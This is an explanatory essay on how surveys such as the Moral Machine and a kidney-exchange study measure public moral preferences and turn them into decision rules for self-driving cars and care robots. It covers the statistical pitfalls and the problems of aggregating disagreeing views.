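The effect for age was 0.49, which is the probability of sparing the younger side minus the probability of sparing the older side. Exactly one side survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability of sparing the younger side, then p − (1 − p) = 0.49 and p = 0.745, so players spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side 25.5%. An effect of 0 would mean an even split. The preference for staying on course had an effect of 0.06, or a split of 53% to 47%.

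These figures depend on which dilemmas the game shows. The age effect seems to pool children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly, so it doesn't measure how players weigh a child's life against a thirty-year-old's. It also comes only from dilemmas in which the two sides differ in age. The researchers later added some dilemmas that had the same kind of character on both sides, but left them out of the main results because including them in equal numbers would have halved most of the character effects. When both sides are young, a young group survives half the time, so even with no change in players' opinions, the average for the young would fall to (74.5 + 50)/2, or 62.25%. The average for the old would rise to 37.75%, and the effect would be 0.245 (own arithmetic).

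### Why 74.5% is not a share of people

The 74.5% is a share of decisions, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of people would save the young. Very different populations could produce the same figure.

| Invented population | Decisions that spare the young |
|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young in about three dilemmas out of four, depending on the other details | 74.5% |
| 74.5% of players always spare the young, and 25.5% always spare the old | 74.5% |
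| 49% always spare the young, and 51% ignore age | 49% + half of 51% = 74.5% |

Most people in the last population give age no weight, so a manufacturer that programmed its cars to favour the young would be going against the majority, which the average does not show.

The average can even favour the opposite of what most people prefer, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed for elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* The same could happen with cars. Suppose 60 out of 100 players would rather save women, but they follow the law first and consider gender only if the law doesn't settle the dilemma. The law settles half of their dilemmas. The other 40 players always save men. The 60 save women in 75% of dilemmas (half of those the law settles, and all the rest). Women therefore survive in 0.6 × 75% = 45% of all decisions and men in 55%, so the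 effect is 0.10 in favour of men, although most players prefer to save women.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the measure because it correctly gives the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected share of the vote. It does, and that is what a campaign manager wants to know. Someone programming a car or a care robot usually wants to know how many people hold a view and how strongly, and the average is not enough to show that. Each player answers several dilemmas, so a researcher can easily remedy this by looking at the answers person by person.

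### What the players preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured people who crossed legally. The preferences for sparing women, fit people and pedestrians, and for staying on course, were weaker.

Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

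Players' personal traits made little difference. None of the six traits in the survey changed any preference by as much as 0.1. Men were about 6 percentage points less inclined than women to spare women (the article prints this as "0.06 percentage point" but appears to mean 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1), and more religious players were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets. No group reversed a preference; even men, on average, favoured sparing women. The survey's six questions are therefore poor at predicting who disagrees, though individuals may still disagree with one another.

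Countries differed more. The researchers calculated nine scores for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players, then used software to group countries with similar scores. This produced three clusters.

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
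- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French ties. Its players favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

The clusters describe differences of degree, since most countries preferred the same side on each factor.

Countries whose values differed more from those of the United States in an international survey also tended to give answers further from the American ones (correlation 0.49 across 72 countries). Among other plausible patterns, players in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for higher-status characters (correlation 0.41). Awad and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the game measures something real, and random clicking is unlikely to have produced them. But squaring the correlation of 0.49 gives 0.24, so about three quarters of the variation between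 countries remains unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show whether people would want a car to act on their answers.

### Who played

The Moral Machine's players were self-selected. They came because the site went viral, and most of those who took the survey were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. A large sample doesn't correct this bias. The standard error of the age effect, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, is only 0.0008, but that precision applies only to the kind of people who play the Moral Machine.

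Awad and colleagues tried to correct for the imbalance among American players by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, so that the sample matched census figures on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for traits the researchers measured, and older women who choose to play an online game about car crashes may not be typical of older women. The researchers also point out that the players resemble the people likely to buy self-driving cars first. That resemblance is more useful for forecasting sales than for representing pedestrians, who don't choose the car.

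Replications are better evidence. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory study by Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann that recorded brain activity, reproduced most of the Moral Machine's behavioural findings with only 34 participants. Bigman and Gray (2020), two critics of the game, ran a larger replication in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They put simplified two-option questions to samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, and got much the same pattern of preferences. So the unusual players are probably not the main problem.

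### No way to choose equality

Bigman and Gray objected mainly to the two-option format. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so when the only choices are to kill the man or kill the woman.

In one study, 2,352 participants chose which of two groups to save, and about half of them, selected at random, could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick one saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also the most popular choice for age, fitness and social status. In another study, 993 people chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people would die, and one that also considered personal features. The first car got 89.9% of the votes.

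When a question was only about gender, 87.7% of respondents chose to save the women. But saving women was one of the weak preferences in the Moral Machine, where the law and the car's path varied as well. That would make sense if many people use gender only to break a tie.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) made three points in defence. One was that players could have ignored age when answering, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. This is true if nearly everyone had ignored age, but if only half had, the effect could still have been 0.49, as in the last row of the table above.

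Their second point, about wording, is stronger. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's question used the word "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a further study of 843 people, where the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Equality remained the majority choice for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

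Their last point drew on previously unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equality. Among 585,531 players, the most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians over passengers, but not for species, number, age or the law. The two methods clearly disagreed on social status, as players had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment on the sliders.

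The sliders are not quite a neutral test. Each one started at an estimate based on the player's own earlier answers, which may have drawn people towards consistency, and the midpoint was not labelled "treat them equally". Still, both sides' data show that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, so the remaining disagreement is about age.

A later study, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), suggests why the age results differ so much. It points out that a car told to "treat them equally" could follow several different rules. If the car is heading for a woman and can only swerve into a man, it might stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between men and women from one crash to the next. Each rule favors neither gender, but they can kill different people. The study gave 102 participants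 questions in which the third option was one of these rules. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67%, and alternation 61%.

The table shows how many people chose the impartial option as its wording became more concrete.

| Study | Impartial option | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
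| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide who to kill without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random, or alternate | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The samples differ and 102 people is a small number, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. But support for ignoring age falls by almost half, while support for ignoring gender hardly changes. Many people seem to favor treating young and old equally in principle, but save the child when they see what equal treatment involves.

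Random choice may do better when the conflict is between passengers and pedestrians. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments that found robust support for a rule giving each side a 50:50 chance of survival. This rule disregards how many people are on each side, so it conflicts with the preference for sparing more people, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine. People's stated preferences for how a car should behave evidently depend a good deal on which rules they can choose from.

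### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

A Moral Machine dilemma can treat it as certain that a pedestrian is a doctor and that she will die. Real cars, however, may misidentify pedestrians and can brake as well as steer, and most of their decisions make an accident only slightly more or less likely.

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020) acknowledges that its dilemmas are simplified. The researchers deliberately left out options such as driving slowly and stopping safely, so that players could not avoid the hard choice. Realistic crashes would involve so many details that the answers would apply only to those crashes. The researchers also argue that rare crashes deserve attention because a single one could do great damage to public trust. These are good reasons for a study of which principles people find appealing, but the researchers don't think the answers alone are enough to program a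 car.

They also give an example of a choice that manufacturers do face. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, its program sets how much room to leave each, and over millions of miles this determines who dies. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, and two programs would each reduce total deaths to 20.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | 80 | 20 |
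| Program A | 15 | 5 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 |

Program A cuts deaths by about 81% for passengers and 75% for cyclists. Program B makes passengers almost completely safe but barely helps cyclists (own calculation). The preference for sparing more lives doesn't favor either program, because total deaths are equal. The Moral Machine measured a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers, but it didn't measure what people think of a safety gain that goes almost entirely to one group.

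Recent studies have asked about risk directly. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had nearly 11,000 people in eight countries decide where in its lane a self-driving car should drive, which affects how likely and how severe an accident would be for others. The answers were strikingly similar across countries. This suggests that some of the cultural disagreement in the Moral Machine is about whose life is worth more, a question that seldom comes up in ordinary driving. It doesn't refute the Moral Machine's three clusters, because that study covered far more countries and asked about different things.

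Showing people the outcome causes a further problem. *Morality on the road* (2025), a study of everyday traffic situations, used vignettes that described the outcome, and its discussion lists this as a limitation. People tend to judge a driver more harshly when a risky manoeuvre happens to end in a crash than when the same manoeuvre ends well, which philosophers call moral luck. A car has to choose before anyone knows the outcome, so it needs judgements about the risk.

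### Features that nobody should have to weigh

In the Moral Machine, people chose between sparing executives and sparing homeless people. Awad and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse valuing some people above others, but they had a scientific reason for asking. Without the question, they would not have found the link between a country's inequality and how its players treated the poor.

Bigman and Gray respond that if the game had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the averages might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

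It clearly applies to status, since the players used the sliders to reject the choices they had made in the dilemmas. Age is harder because many people keep their preference for children even after they have had the chance to reject it. The German ethics rules for automated driving nevertheless prohibit distinctions based on age or any other personal feature.

Psychologists who study prejudice have to ask about it, but when researchers ask about it while collecting values for a machine to act on, others can use the answers to build or judge machines. Other researchers have since built a voting system for cars on the Moral Machine's data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the players' averages on all nine factors, including social status, as the standard of human preference and scores language models against it. On social status, a model scores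 better the more closely its preference for executives over homeless people matches the players' preference.

### Running such a study now

Imagine that the hospital wants to use this method to decide when its care robot should report a refused medicine.

The hospital needs only about 1,070 randomly chosen people to estimate a percentage to within 3 points (own arithmetic). The Moral Machine needed millions of players because it compared 130 countries. Whom the hospital surveys matters more than how many, so it should recruit patients, relatives and nurses in known proportions instead of posting an open link. It should also expect to exclude some participants. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of the 2,999 people in their main study for failing at least one attention check, such as a question about what they had eaten for breakfast.

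The factors should be things that the robot can detect and that the hospital would let it act on. The danger of missing a dose meets both conditions, but a patient's wealth does not, because the hospital would not let the robot act on it. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes hybrid methods that combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement, and experts could vet the list of factors before anybody answers a question. They could also add practical considerations that a pure moral dilemma leaves out, since people who buy or live with a machine have to weigh these together with its ethics. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), a study of 1,032 Koreans, compared the importance of a car's ethical rule with that of its safety record and of who is liable for an accident.

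A dilemma will usually need more than two options. An "equal" option should state what the robot will do, as bluntly as the other options do. People can judge a rule like "Ignore the patient's age and call the doctor whenever she misses two doses", whereas nearly everyone will choose "treat all patients equally". "Unsure" should be a separate option. In a forced choice, people who can't decide and people who think a feature is irrelevant both split about evenly, so their answers look identical. But the robot should ignore the feature if people think it's irrelevant, and perhaps fetch a human if they can't decide. The hospital could also offer a compromise, as in the experiment for *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), where people chose among the two original options, a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem.

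Extra options can make the results less informative. If 90% of people choose "equal", the remaining answers reveal little about how people would trade one value against another when the robot can't avoid the trade-off. To address this, Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to a version with or without the third option. A cheaper solution is to ask everyone who picks "equal" or "unsure" a follow-up question about what the robot should do if it had to choose.

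Finally, the vignettes should give risks instead of outcomes. If a patient "will die without the drug", respondents have almost nothing to decide. The hospital could state that 1 in 100 patients who miss this dose end up in intensive care, and vary the number between vignettes. If most people respect the refusal at 1 in 100 but want the doctor called at 10 in 100, the robot's threshold belongs between the two, and a second round of questions can narrow it down.

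## Turning judgements into a decision rule

The hospital's survey can cover only some refusals, so the care robot needs a rule for the rest. A program can search for a logical condition that fits all the verdicts, or estimate how much weight people give to each feature. Both methods depend on which features the program is given.

### Choosing the features

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) let the public choose which patient attributes to consider. They asked 100 people to name four that a policy for allocating kidneys ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. People named age as relevant 80 times and as irrelevant 10 times. The counts were 53 and 5 for health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use, and 44 and 9 for other health problems. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and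 5, and the researchers kept only the first three.

An open question like this records what comes to mind. Only nine people named criminal records as relevant, but Freedman and colleagues think more might have approved of using them if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised the number of people who named it.

Awad and colleagues, including Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, would have experts choose the features. They concede that experts can be biased too, and suggest that citizens could propose features for experts to screen.

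If the program isn't given a feature that people's judgements depend on, it may rely on a correlated feature instead. Suppose people want the robot to ring the doctor about confused patients and to accept refusals from lucid ones. The vignettes mention confusion, but the designer gives the program only the patient's age. If 80% of the elderly patients in the vignettes are confused, compared with 20% of the younger ones, people will want the doctor called for those same percentages. The program will then learn to call whenever an elderly patient refuses, including a lucid woman of 80 whose refusal everyone in the survey would have accepted. If the designer had varied age and confusion independently, the program would have given age no weight, but it still couldn't have distinguished a confused patient's refusal from a lucid one's.

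Designers also deliberately leave features out. Freedman and colleagues did not mention race in their patient descriptions, so the algorithm could not learn to use it, though they warn that subtler bias can remain. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that omitting race from the Moral Machine was itself an ethical choice. They say the result no longer describes the culture accurately, and it isn't ethically sound either, because nobody has evaluated the remaining preferences. The second point resembles Bigman and Gray's objection to weighing gender, age and status.

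### Principles made of lower bounds

Inductive logic programming methods search for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Awad and colleagues apply them to moral verdicts in three steps.

1. Someone scores each action on each duty with a whole number. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it, and zero if it does neither.
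2. The program subtracts the scores of the rejected action from those of the preferred one.
3. It looks for lower bounds that these differences always meet, and that the same differences with their signs reversed never meet.

A principle can have several clauses, each with its own bounds. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the bounds in at least one clause. For the care robot, Awad and colleagues give an example with two clauses, in which each difference is the score for notifying the doctor minus the score for accepting the refusal. The robot should notify the doctor if

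- the harm difference is at least 1, or
- the benefit difference is at least 2 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

A high harm score means the action prevents harm. The bound of −1 limits how much autonomy the robot may give up for a benefit. Awad and colleagues invented this principle to show what the method would produce, so it doesn't record anyone's actual verdicts. The table applies it to two medicines, with illustrative scores.

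| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine prevents harm:** notify | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| accept | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Medicine relieves symptoms:** notify | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| accept | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| difference | 0 | +2 | −2 |

With the first medicine, the harm difference of 2 is enough, and the robot notifies the doctor however much autonomy suffers. With the second, the benefit difference reaches 2, but the autonomy difference is below −1. Neither clause applies, so the robot accepts the refusal. (Strictly, the principle doesn't favour accepting either, so accepting has to be the robot's default.)

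A small change in scoring reverses the second result. Someone might score a call to the doctor as 0 for autonomy, since the patient can still say no when the doctor arrives. The autonomy difference is then −1 and the robot calls the doctor. The people who assign the integers can therefore influence the robot's decision as much as the people who give the verdicts.

The method should also produce a policy that people can read. Awad and colleagues translate their example into English as a rule that the robot should notify the doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient stands to lose a substantial benefit. This translation leaves out the limit on autonomy. Under the English rule, the robot would notify the doctor about the painkiller with either scoring, so a nurse who approved that rule would be approving a different one from the one the robot runs.

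To learn a principle, the program starts with bounds so low that every action meets them. It raises them step by step until no rejected action meets them all. It then sets aside the cases this clause covers and starts a new clause for the rest. Awad and colleagues ran this procedure on the majority verdicts for sixteen Moral Machine dilemmas, based on about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 players. In all sixteen, the majority spared the pedestrians who were crossing legally.

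The resulting principle has conditions on age and gender as well as on the law, although the law alone explains every verdict. One of its two clauses allows an action that is up to 2 points worse on legality, 3 points worse for females and 1 point worse for the young. The bound on legality separates the sixteen cases because their legality differences are all +3 or −3, but new cases can fall in between. Suppose the car must hit either a woman crossing legally or a girl crossing illegally. On the same scoring, sparing the girl is 2 points worse on legality and 2 points better for the young, which the clause allows. Sparing the woman is 2 points worse for the young, which neither clause allows. The car would therefore spare the girl (own working), although the majority had sided with the law every time. None of the sixteen dilemmas set a child against an adult, so this preference comes from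 how the search set the bounds, though the players might have agreed with it. Awad and colleagues call such verdicts on untested cases provisional.

They use a second algorithm to state the policy for human readers. It starts with the strictest possible bounds and loosens them just enough to admit every preferred action. Their worked table seems to use verdicts they invented for an earlier demonstration. It gives a legality bound of −3, which every action in the set meets. With the players' verdicts, the algorithm gives a bound of +3 (own working), which does amount to sparing people who obey the law.

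### Weights and probabilities

The weighted alternative treats verdicts as partly random. In the Bradley-Terry model, each option has a positive score p, and the probability that someone picks option i over option j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the scoring method with three patients and 100 choices for each pair. People pick A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times and B over C 58 times. If A's score is fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 choices. The fit is close but not exact, because only two scores can be adjusted to match three percentages.

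To cover options that nobody has compared, the score has to depend on features. The logistic choice model adds up the weights of an option's features to get a total s, and sets p equal to e to the power s. The formula then becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If someone's weights are 0.8 for each life and an extra 0.5 for a child, sparing two adults scores 1.6 and sparing one child scores 1.3. The difference is 0.3, and 1/(1 + e^−0.3) is about 0.57, so this person would spare the two adults about 57% of the time.

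A program fits the model by finding the weights under which the observed answers are most probable. The size of the weights also reflects how consistent the answers are. If both weights were ten times larger, the priorities would be the same, but the difference in scores would be 3 and the probability about 95%. A robot doesn't need to copy people's inconsistency, since it can always choose the option with the higher score.

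### Estimating one person's weights from a few answers

The 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session are too few to estimate one player's weights for 18 features such as "old", "female" or "doctor". *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around the average of a group, such as a country. The program estimates the group's average, its spread and each person's weights together. A person's estimated weights stay near the group's average when there are few answers, and move away from it as the person answers more.

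A simplified, invented case shows how the borrowing works. In Eve's group, the average extra weight for a child is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Eve's eight answers alone suggest 1.4, but with a standard error of 0.6. The model combines the two figures, counting each in proportion to 1 over its squared uncertainty:

(0.5/0.3² + 1.4/0.6²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.6²) ≈ 0.68

If Eve answered sixteen times as many questions and her answers still indicated 1.4, her standard error would fall to 0.15 and the estimate would rise to 1.22.

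The model also learns which weights are correlated. People who value infants highly probably value pregnant women highly too, so an answer about one shifts the estimate for the other.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used players' first eight answers to predict their other five. Accuracy improved as they enlarged the group from 4 people to 128. The model did better than one that gave everybody the same weights and one that estimated each person in isolation. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, players took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that people find these choices hard.

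Borrowing from other people's answers works least well for people with unusual views. Eve may give children nearly three times the usual extra weight, but after eight answers the model's estimate for her is only slightly different from those for her neighbours. A hospital that used such a model would need to ask people like her more questions.

### The kidney-exchange study

Freedman and colleagues derived weights from survey answers and used them in an algorithm that allocates kidneys. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets may tie. For example, suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, so the algorithm needs a rule for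 choosing which of the two gets a kidney.

Freedman and colleagues made eight patient profiles from their three features. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, giving 8,092 answers. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers together, first with a separate score for each profile and then with one weight for each feature.

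| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Separate scores | Scores from three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | Heavy | Yes | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | Heavy | Yes | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects what looks like a printing error. The article lists the profiles in order of popularity but seems to list these scores in order of profile number, which puts six of them in the wrong rows. In this model, each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed amount, so the score for a patient with two drawbacks must be the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The corrected order follows this rule (0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038), unlike the printed one.

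With the correction, three weights closely reproduce the eight separate scores and rank the patients in the same order. Being 70 counted most against a patient, followed by heavy drinking and then cancer.

A score of 0.236 means that people would pick the top patient over the second about 81% of the time, not that the second patient's life is worth a quarter as much. An algorithm that added up scores would save one patient of the first kind instead of four of the second, since 4 × 0.236 is only 0.944 (own arithmetic). Nobody in the survey answered a question about that kind of choice. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of matches, then chooses the set of that size with the highest total score.

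They simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs overall. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match, but with them, the top patients in the table were matched nearly twice as often as the bottom ones. The scores raised the match rate for the top three profiles and lowered it for the bottom three, all 70-year-olds.

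Nearly all of the change affected pairs in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. These pairs are hard to match, so the change mainly hurt older patients who already had a poor chance of being matched.

Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), and the matches hardly changed. A survey used only to break ties therefore mainly has to get the ranking right. The sizes of the gaps between scores would probably matter too if the algorithm could give up a transplant to help a higher-scoring patient.

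The researchers call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights. The participants had no expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real exchange would also have to account for more than two ages.

### Contradictory answers, explanations and data

A principle made of lower bounds can't fit contradictory answers, such as when one nurse would notify the doctor and another would accept the refusal in an identical case. Awad and colleagues avoid this by taking the majority's verdict on each case before the learning starts, but a majority of 51% then counts the same as one of 99%. A weighted model keeps information about the size of the majority, because an even split produces nearly equal scores.

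Lower bounds make a decision easier to explain than weights do. When the robot notifies the doctor, it can report which clause applied, and a developer can trace that clause back to the cases that produced it. Weights can be inspected too, but a weighted decision adds up all the considerations, so there may be no single reason for it.

Lower bounds can also express rules that no set of weights can. When no harm is involved, the care-robot principle gives these answers.

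| Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Accept the refusal |
| 2 | −1 | Notify the doctor |
| 3 | −2 | Accept the refusal |

Each row adds one point of benefit and takes away one point of autonomy, so a weighted total changes by the same amount at each step. Across the rows, the total can rise enough for the robot to start calling or fall enough for it to stop, but not both (own example). The pattern could make sense, since a person might think that the first benefit is too small to bother the doctor about and that the third takes away too much autonomy. Awad and colleagues reject linear weights for this kind of reason and cite an earlier proof that such weights cannot capture how duties interact.

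The methods need different amounts of data. Awad and colleagues learned a principle from sixteen majority verdicts, each based on at least 400 answers. A few more well-chosen dilemmas would have filled the gap about children and adults. Kim and colleagues' model needs only eight answers from each person, but it also needs answers from a group so that it can use them to inform its estimates for each individual. Freedman and colleagues could ask about every pair because they had only eight profiles. Ten yes-or-no features would make 1,024 profiles and more than 500,000 pairs (own arithmetic), so a survey with that many features has to rely on feature weights.

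Active learning uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question, which can reduce the number of questions needed. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method's success depends on the model's assumptions about the person's preferences and on how much the person's answers vary.

### Do people reason with weights?

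Three weights fit the averages in the kidney study well, but they could do so even if few of the 289 participants decided by adding up weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices.

Ten of the 20 participants treated a feature non-linearly, for example by using a threshold. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but didn't want to compare one child's loss with two children's. Others said that dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. Some decided by the most important feature and looked at the next only when patients were nearly equal on the first. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

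A linear model misdescribes someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. If each dependent has a weight of 0.8, the model predicts that she will choose a parent of three over an otherwise identical parent of one 83% of the time, although she is indifferent between them. It also predicts that she will choose the parent of one over a childless patient only 69% of the time, although she would nearly always do so. A designer who knew this could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, but other participants wanted to count them.

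Yet when Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many picked adding up weights as closest to their own method. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. The interviews have limits. The choices were unusually hard, because the researchers chose two of the three comparisons on the grounds that people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. A person's explanation of a choice may also differ from what actually produced it.

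Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, looked for the same habits in people's choices instead of their explanations. Their two-stage model first learns how a person transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the results into a choice. They fitted it separately to each of 55 people who had judged pairs of kidney patients, using 70% of each person's answers to predict the rest. They also tested it on simulated decision-makers that followed rules like those from the interviews.

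| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the more realistic two-stage model predicted hardly any better than the logistic model's plain weights, but it showed more about how they decided. For one participant, the logistic model showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model also showed that the first dependent counted far more than the second, and that extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

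Logistic weights seem good enough if the goal is only to predict answers to more questions of the same kind. Any model will make some errors because individual people's answers are unstable, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes of kidney studies. But a robot that has to explain itself, or that meets patients unlike those in the survey, needs the thresholds as well. A model can sometimes predict choices well and still be simple enough to explain them. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used machine learning on Moral Machine data to arrive at such a model.

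A more basic problem is that people may have views about a whole rule that no single case reveals. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who doesn't want a rule to harm protected groups disproportionately. That person's preference in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. In the kidney study, a participant could prefer the younger patient in every pair and still object to a system that keeps leaving older patients with type O blood unmatched. Flanigan and Si show that pairwise comparisons can erase such priorities completely, even when the researcher suspects they exist.

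They also show that their model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when people judge each case separately and any indecision is just noise. But real indecision can come from a conflict between priorities, as when someone must choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving her mother. A forced answer hides that conflict and may be arbitrary. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

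Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their choices. A hospital could also simulate a month of its robot's decisions, break them down by age and ward, and ask the nurses whether they would still want the rule.

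## Whose answers count and how to combine them

The kidney study merged everyone's views into one set of weights, without a separate step for settling disagreements. A hospital that wants its care robot to follow "people's values" has to decide whose values count and what to do when those people disagree.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three questions.

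- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the designer find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does the designer combine them into one view that the machine can act on?

Baum thinks designers can't avoid making ethical choices of their own by asking society, as some hope to, because society has no single overall view and different procedures produce different results. Designers also can't leave the machine to find out who should have a vote, since it would have to start by asking somebody, much as extending the vote to women in the United States depended on the votes of men.

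The way researchers measure people's values can greatly change the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of the spread comes from asking about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured the rates. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy, and either behavior could be said to reflect her true values.

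One proposed solution is to measure what people would want if they had thought everything through. Baum doubts that such reflection reliably improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children.

Aggregation can fail even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose three nurses rank the robot's options (my own example, based on a paradox Condorcet described in 1785).

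| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse X | Accept | Remind again | Call the doctor |
| Nurse Y | Remind again | Call the doctor | Accept |
| Nurse Z | Call the doctor | Accept | Remind again |

Two of the three prefer accepting to reminding, two prefer reminding to calling, and two prefer calling to accepting, so every option loses to another. Counting how strongly each person holds each preference could settle the choice, but then the hospital must compare those strengths between people. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else, and two such values can conflict.

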